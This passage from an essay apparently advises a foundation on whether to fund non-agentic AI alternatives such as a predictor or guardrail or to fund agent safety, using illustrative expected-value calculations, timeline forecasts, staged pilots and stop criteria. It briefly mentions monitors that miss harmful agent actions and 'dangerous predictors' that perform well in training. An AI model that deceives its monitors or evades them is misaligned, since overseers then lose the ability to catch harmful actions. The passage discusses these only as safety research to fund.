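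Muehlhauser once defended MIRI by arguing that even if six teams were careful, a seventh would build an agent. MIRI now wants governments to stop every team from building one. It doesn't expect this to be easy, but it thinks technical research is even less likely to prevent a disaster. If MIRI is right, the foundation's adviser and its applicant are both wrong, because neither safer agents nor a safer alternative will be ready soon enough.

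MIRI knew its own research best, which was mostly mathematical theory, so its change of strategy is good evidence that such theory was going slowly, but weaker evidence about other technical work. The outside review of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, took only months. Dalrymple also concluded that he had less time than he'd thought, so he chose technical projects with quicker results. His favourite is a firewall with a proof that it works, since engineers can test and improve software much faster than they can a power grid.

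A funder who follows MIRI also has to consider how long policy takes. Ammann thinks countries have become less likely to agree in time even on a gatekeeper, which would let them keep building powerful AI. A treaty to stop building it would require them to give up far more.

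## How can a funder work out whether a grant is worth it?

The foundation can compare the applicant's project with its best rival by estimating how much each would reduce the risk from AI. Nobody has measured most of the quantities these estimates need, so the inputs below are made up, except those with a named source, and a funder would replace them with its own guesses. The calculation still shows which assumptions determine the result, and those are the ones worth paying to check.

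### What the premise does to the value

Let *a* be the probability that the premise is true and agent AI will arrive whatever the foundation does. A grant is then worth

value = (1 − *a*) × value if people can hold agents back + *a* × value if they cannot

If people can hold agents back, a good alternative might persuade governments to do it. A funder could score that as 10 units of risk reduction. If people cannot, the alternative might still serve as a guardrail or help with safety research, which would score 1 unit. A rival grant to make agents safer would score 0.5 units in the first case and 2 in the second.

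| Probability that the premise is true | Value of the alternative | Value of agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

An adviser who is completely certain of the premise should therefore value the alternative at 1, not 0. To reach 0, the adviser would also have to assume, as the original argument does without saying so, that an alternative is useful only if it prevents agents.

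The premise can still change which grant is better. In this example, the alternative is better if *a* is below about 0.905, and agent safety is better above that. The alternative loses nearly half its value as *a* rises from 0.9 to 1, because at 0.9 more than half of that value comes from the 10 per cent chance that people can hold agents back. Few people can tell a 90 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one, so a funder whose estimate is in this range should look for other reasons to prefer one grant.

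### From a grant to a change in risk

The scores of 10 and 1 stand for a longer calculation. A grant reduces risk only if several things go well in turn:

reduction = chance that the research works × chance that it is ready in time × chance that developers adopt it × share of the risk that it removes × risk

For a grant of $100 million, the foundation might estimate the following.

| Step | Input | Product so far |
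|---|---|---|
| The research works | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It is ready in time | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Developers adopt it | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Share of the risk that it removes | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Risk of a catastrophe without it | 10% | 0.03 percentage points |

The foundation then has to subtract the harm from capability spillover. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the research helps agent developers enough to add 0.2 percentage points to the risk, the expected harm is 0.01 points. The grant therefore reduces the risk by 0.02 points, from 10 to 9.98 per cent.

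If spending the same $100 million on agent safety would cut the 10 per cent risk by one five-hundredth of its size, it would also remove 0.02 percentage points. The two grants are then equally good, and a change in any one input can make one better than the other.

| Change | Net reduction | Compared with agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 points | Equal |
| Chance of being ready in time falls to 0.1 | 0 | Worthless |
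| Chance of adoption rises to 0.5 | 0.05 points | Two and a half times as good |
| Chance of spillover rises to 15% | 0 | Worthless |

If readiness falls below 0.1, the grant increases the risk, because the spillover outweighs what is left of the benefit.

The foundation should estimate each input on the assumption that the earlier steps have gone well. Companies may ignore most safety methods but use an excellent one, so the foundation should estimate how likely they are to adopt a predictor that works and is ready in time. That chance could be much higher than the usual adoption rate. If the predictor could reduce risk in two ways, such as by acting as a guardrail and by checking safety research, the foundation should calculate each reduction separately and add the results, without counting the same harm twice.

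The chance that the research works is the hardest input to guess. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model, in which researchers solve a problem as soon as total spending reaches a certain threshold, but nobody knows the threshold beforehand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that the chance of solving the problem with one more dollar is *k*/*z*, where *z* is everything spent so far and *k* is a constant. Adding up the dollars in a grant of size *g* gives

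chance of success = *p* × ln((*z* + *g*)/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

where *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*.

Suppose people have spent $20 million on an alternative so far, and the foundation thinks there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times that, or $2 billion. A grant of $100 million then has a 19 per cent chance of solving the problem, close to the 0.2 in the table. If people had already spent $200 million without success, and the foundation thought there was an even chance of success by the time the total reached $20 billion, the same grant would have only a 4 per cent chance.

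The total cost of a solution has a fairly small effect on the model's result, because *y* appears only inside a logarithm. If the foundation in the first case needed a thousand times the money spent so far, instead of a hundred, to have an even chance, the grant's chance of success would fall from 19 to 13 per cent. Cotton-Barratt concludes that the size of the benefit and the money already spent usually matter more than how hard the problem is. He makes an exception for problems that may be impossible, or that nobody could solve soon. A sceptic might put the full version of Scientist AI in that group, and would then have to lower *p* itself.

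The second digit of such results means little. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* says a simple version of the method should get "around the right order of magnitude". If each of the four fractions in the first table could be half or twice as large, the reduction before spillover could be anything from 0.002 to 0.48 percentage points. A tie at 0.02 is therefore no evidence that the grants are equally good.

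### Will it be ready in time?

Whether an alternative will be ready in time depends on when it will work and when agents will become dangerous enough to make it necessary. Forecasts relevant to the second date differ by more than twenty years.

The AI Futures Project's regular forecasts of AI progress are among the fastest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using the AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

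They based this mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But it also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so a funder cannot check the reasoning.

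Others who have seen the same report are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

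The slowest forecast gives 2050 as the median year for AGI, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. It comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost.

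A funder should give the 2050 date some weight, but not much. The panel answered before METR's report and the attack on Hugging Face. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasters who underestimated progress when it was fast may do better when it is slow.

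Naam's figures are good evidence that AI will take longer to replace researchers, but weaker evidence that it will take longer to become dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a hundred agents each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one gets in is over 99 per cent. A funder needs to know when agents could cause a catastrophe, and none of these forecasters predicts that. It could happen well before an AI can do every office job.

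The foundation can combine these conflicting forecasts into a single number by choosing a few possible dates and giving each a weight. The table below compares a funder who takes all the forecasts seriously with one who is nearly convinced by the fast one.

| Dangerous agents arrive | Chance that the alternative is ready first | Weight given by a funder who is unsure | Weight given by a funder who expects 2027 |
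|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| End of 2030 | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 2050 | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| **Readiness** | | **0.30** | **0.13** |

Readiness is the sum of the chances, each multiplied by its weight. For the unsure funder it is 0.3, the value that made the two grants equal in the earlier calculation. For the other funder, the net reduction falls to 0.003 percentage points, about a seventh of the reduction that funding agent safety would give.

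The 2050 date has only a fifth of the weight but supplies three fifths of the unsure funder's readiness. This makes the grant look better than it is, because with that much time somebody else might build the alternative without the foundation's help. Cotton-Barratt argues that, in research generally, if nobody does the work now, somebody will probably do it later, so the benefit of paying now is getting the result sooner. If there is a 70 per cent chance that another group would have finished by 2050, and a 10 per cent chance by 2030, readiness falls from 0.30 to 0.16. The net reduction is then 0.006 points.

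The value of finishing earlier depends on when agents are likely to become dangerous. In August, the AI Futures Project's Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive by January 2030, and 80 per cent by January 2035, if development went as fast as technically possible. The probability rises by an average of 4 percentage points a year between those dates. If agents became dangerous when that AI arrived, a grant that moved a finished alternative from January 2032 to January 2031 would get it ready in time, when it would otherwise have been late, in only 4 per cent of cases. By the November forecast, an extra year in 2027 could matter about ten times as much, but only for something that researchers can finish in 2027. A guardrail made from an existing model might be finished in time, but a predictor trained from scratch almost certainly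 would not.

These forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI able to replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to replace researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors all expected one in 2027. A foundation that estimated readiness in the summer would have had to redo the estimate before making the payment.

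### How to divide the money

A funder can also divide its money between agent safety and alternatives. The best division depends on how fast each field runs out of good opportunities.

Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many different problems, results tend to grow with the logarithm of the money spent, because researchers solve the cheapest problems first. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as raising it from $20 million to $40 million. He cites new drugs in the United States, where the number of approvals a year stayed roughly constant while spending on research grew exponentially. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the same rule follows if a problem's importance and tractability do not change as people spend more on it.

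If *A* is total spending on agent safety and *B* is total spending on alternatives, the combined value is

*w*₁ ln *A* + *w*₂ ln *B*

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how much each field deserves. An extra dollar is worth *w*₁/*A* in the first field and *w*₂/*B* in the second. The division is best when these are equal, which means that total spending should be in the same ratio as the weights.

Suppose a foundation thinks agent safety deserves nine times as much funding as alternatives. Other funders spend $190 million on agent safety and $10 million on alternatives, and the foundation has $20 million to add. The total will be $220 million, of which agent safety should get $198 million and alternatives $22 million. The foundation should therefore give $8 million to agent safety and $12 million to alternatives. Most of its money goes to the field it considers much less important, because other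 funders have given that field less than its share.

If the others already spend $170 million on agent safety and $30 million on alternatives, alternatives have more than their $22 million without the grant, and the whole grant should go to agent safety. Changing the foundation's weights can also change the split, even though the alternatives themselves are the same in every case. With the original spending, alternatives would get only $1 million of the grant at weights of 19 to 1, but all $20 million at 4 to 1.

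In the original case, a foundation that gave everything to alternatives would lose only about 5 per cent of the value its money could have added, compared with about 22 per cent if it gave everything to agent safety. A funder that can manage only one grant well may therefore be right to make just one.

Cotton-Barratt calls the logarithmic rule a first-order approximation and warns that returns may be higher early in a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, going from $20 million to $40 million achieves about 1.4 times as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Alternatives to agent AI are a young field, so they might deserve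 more funding than the logarithmic rule implies.

But the rule fails for a project that needs a minimum budget. If a good enough predictor costs at least $40 million, the $12 million grant would bring spending on alternatives to only $22 million and buy nothing useful. The foundation should either find partners who will pay the rest or keep its money for agent safety.

The rule also assumes that other funders do not react. Suppose they move $1 from alternatives to agent safety for every $2 that the foundation gives to alternatives. The foundation would then have to give $24 million to bring spending on alternatives to $22 million. It has only $20 million, so its best choice would be to give all of it to alternatives. If its grant attracted other donors instead, it could give less than $12 million. Asking the other funders what they plan to do takes little effort, and the answer could change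 the division more than another month spent refining the weights.

### Paying in stages

A grant that isn't worth making all at once may be worth making in two parts. To see why, it helps to express results in money. Call a result worth $300 million if it reduces risk by as much as $300 million spent on agent safety would. A project that costs $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of such a result has an expected gain, in millions, of

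0.2 × 300 − 100 = −40

The foundation should turn it down. But suppose a $10 million pilot would show for certain whether the project will succeed, and the foundation pays the other $90 million only if it will. The expected gain is now

−10 + 0.2 × (300 − 90) = +32

The project and its chance of success are the same as before. The foundation gains because it saves $90 million in the four out of five cases where the project would have failed.

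Real pilots are rarely conclusive. A small predictor might do well and a large one fail, or the other way round, so the value of a pilot depends on how often its result is wrong.

| Plan | Chance that the pilot succeeds | Chance that the project works if the pilot succeeds | Expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 million at once | No pilot | No pilot | −40 |
| Conclusive pilot | 20% | 100% | +32 |
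| Pilot passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones | 40% | 40% | +2 |
| Pilot passes 80% of good projects and 50% of bad ones | 56% | 29% | −10 |

After a successful pilot, the foundation should continue only if the project has at least a 30 per cent chance of working, since the remaining cost is $90 million and the result is worth $300 million. In the last row the chance is only 29 per cent, so the foundation would stop even if the pilot succeeded. It therefore shouldn't pay for the pilot, because an experiment has no value for a decision that none of its possible results would change.

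This gives the foundation a good reason to pay for better pilots. If better pilots cut the share of bad projects that pass from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected gain rises from $2 million to $16 million, before subtracting the cost of the improvement. Independent testers, or a second team that repeats the experiment, could therefore be worth several million dollars even if they contributed nothing to the design. The small comparison between LawZero's method and ordinary models, which might need about $5 million of computing, would suit such a pilot.

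A pilot also takes time. If this one delays the full project by a year, more dangerous agents are likely to appear first, and a successful result might be worth only $200 million. The conclusive pilot would still have an expected gain of $12 million, but the less reliable one would have an expected loss of $10 million, its full cost. Interest on the unspent money makes little difference, since $90 million at 3 per cent earns $2.7 million in a year. If time is short, the foundation could let the team hire people and prepare data for the second stage during the pilot, which would shorten the delay but cost more if the pilot failed.

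### Betting on the world where the work matters

Someone who wants to fund the full Predictor might argue that the funder should assume agents will become dangerous later than 2027, because nothing can be ready by then and the funder's decision matters only if there is more time.

A funder comparing two grants can ignore any future in which neither would have an effect, because it adds zero to the value of both. But the funder can't ignore a future just because one of the grants would be useless there. Suppose an alternative to agent AI would reduce risk by 5 units if agents arrive late and by 0 if they arrive early, while better monitoring would reduce it by 2 units in either case. If the chance of a late arrival is 20 per cent, the expected reduction is 1 unit for the alternative and 2 for monitoring. A funder who assumed a late arrival would compare 5 with 2 and choose the wrong grant.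 The alternative is better only if the chance of a late arrival is above 40 per cent.

Several such assumptions together can make a project look sensible when it has almost no chance of being useful. A funder might assume that agents arrive late (a 20 per cent chance), that companies adopt the alternative (25 per cent) and that nobody else would have built it (30 per cent). Each assumption is convenient because the grant is useless without it. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 1.5 per cent, and the funder has to multiply the benefit by that figure.

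People who expect agents very soon can make the opposite mistake. thezvi warns against plans that would take too long if the crucial events came in 2027, but also against plans that would fail if those events came later. If every funder paid only for work that would be finished next year, and 2030 arrived without a catastrophe, the field would have nothing new to offer. A single foundation doesn't have to fund work for every possible timeline. It can find out what others have already funded and fill the largest gap, as it would when dividing money between fields.

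### Tiny chances and huge stakes

The grant in the first calculation reduced the risk of a catastrophe by a net 0.02 percentage points, which is a one in 5,000 chance of preventing it. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the grant would save 1.6 million lives on average for $100 million, or about $63 a life. Even if the estimate of lives saved were a hundred times too high, few charities could save a life for less.

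Karnofsky rejected this kind of argument for donating to the Singularity Institute, calling it a form of Pascal's Mugging. In that thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for somebody's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can keep promising more until the reward multiplied by its tiny probability exceeds the value of the wallet. Karnofsky noted that the Institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument.

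Tiny probabilities are especially likely to mislead a donor who counts future generations. If 10¹⁵ people might live after us, one chance in a trillion of saving them all counts as saving a thousand lives. Nobody can tell one chance in a trillion from none, so almost any project with a story about the distant future would qualify for funding.

One chance in 5,000 is not tiny in this sense, and people regularly pay to avoid dangers of that size. An insurer that charges for a one in 5,000 risk of fire can check the figure against thousands of houses, but the foundation's figure is a product of guesses about something that has never happened. The objection is therefore strongest when no evidence could show that the guesses are wrong. It also applies to agent safety, since the rival grant had the same one chance in 5,000.

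The foundation can allow for weak evidence by moving each estimate towards what similar grants usually achieve. On a logarithmic scale, the fraction of the distance that the estimate should keep is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is how much grants really differ from one another and *e* is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose a typical $100 million grant reduces risk by 0.002 percentage points, and most such grants are within a factor of three of that, which makes *s* about 0.5. Both of the foundation's grants have estimates of 0.02, ten times the typical figure. The estimate for the alternative could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so *e* is 1 and the estimate keeps a fifth of the distance. It falls to about 0.003. If tests on real agents have reduced the likely error for agent safety to a factor of two, *e* is 0.3, and that estimate falls only to about 0.011.

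Agent safety is now ahead, although neither original estimate has changed. The people who want to build an alternative can close this gap by producing evidence. If a pilot confirmed the figure of 0.02 and reduced the likely error to a factor of two, the alternative would again be as good as agent safety. Arguing about how terrible a catastrophe would be does not close the gap, because it would be just as terrible whichever project failed to prevent it.

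### When to stop and when to pay more

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Institute had committed only to measures of success that were basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He thought complex plans usually fail if people have no way to notice mistakes along the way. A funder can avoid this by agreeing with the applicant, before the first payment, on which results would end the grant and which would increase it.

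| What the foundation checks | Reason to stop | Reason to pay more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of small predictors against ordinary models of the same size | They fall further behind as the models grow | They catch up as the models grow, and an outside team gets the same result |
| Search for dangerous predictors | Testers often find them among predictors that did well in training | Several independent teams search hard and find none |
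| Harmful actions that existing monitors miss | The guardrail catches fewer than one in ten | The guardrail catches more than half |
| Interest from companies that build agents | None will run the guardrail even for nothing | One signs a contract to use it on unreleased agents |
| Chance of being ready in time, recalculated every three months | Below 0.1 | Above 0.3 |
| Capability spillover | A company uses the method to build stronger agents and drops the safety rules | Outside reviewers find that it helps guardrails much more than agents |
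| Other funding | Somebody else will pay for the same work | Others will pay for the researchers but not for independent tests |

The readiness limits come from the first calculation, in which the grant was worthless at a readiness of 0.1 and as good as agent safety at 0.3. They would change with the other inputs. For example, if a contract raised the chance of adoption from 0.25 to 0.5, the alternative would match agent safety at a readiness of 0.15.

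A reason to stop one part of the work may be a reason to expand another. If forecasts leave too little time to train a predictor from scratch, the foundation can move the money to a guardrail made from an existing model. If small predictors turn out to be less accurate than ordinary models, a company might still want one as a second check, provided it catches what the first monitor misses. But ending the grant doesn't undo spillover, so the foundation has to check for it before each release.

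Progress elsewhere can also be a reason to stop a grant. ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant because general models had improved so fast. A foundation should likewise stop funding non-agentic guardrails if companies start to build good ones themselves, even if its own researchers are doing well.

When the pilot ends, the $10 million has already been spent, so only the remaining $90 million counts as a cost of continuing. That can be hard to accept for a grant officer who chose the project, has known the researchers for two years and would have to tell forty people that their jobs are ending. The foundation could have someone who had no part in choosing the project compare the results with the agreed limits.
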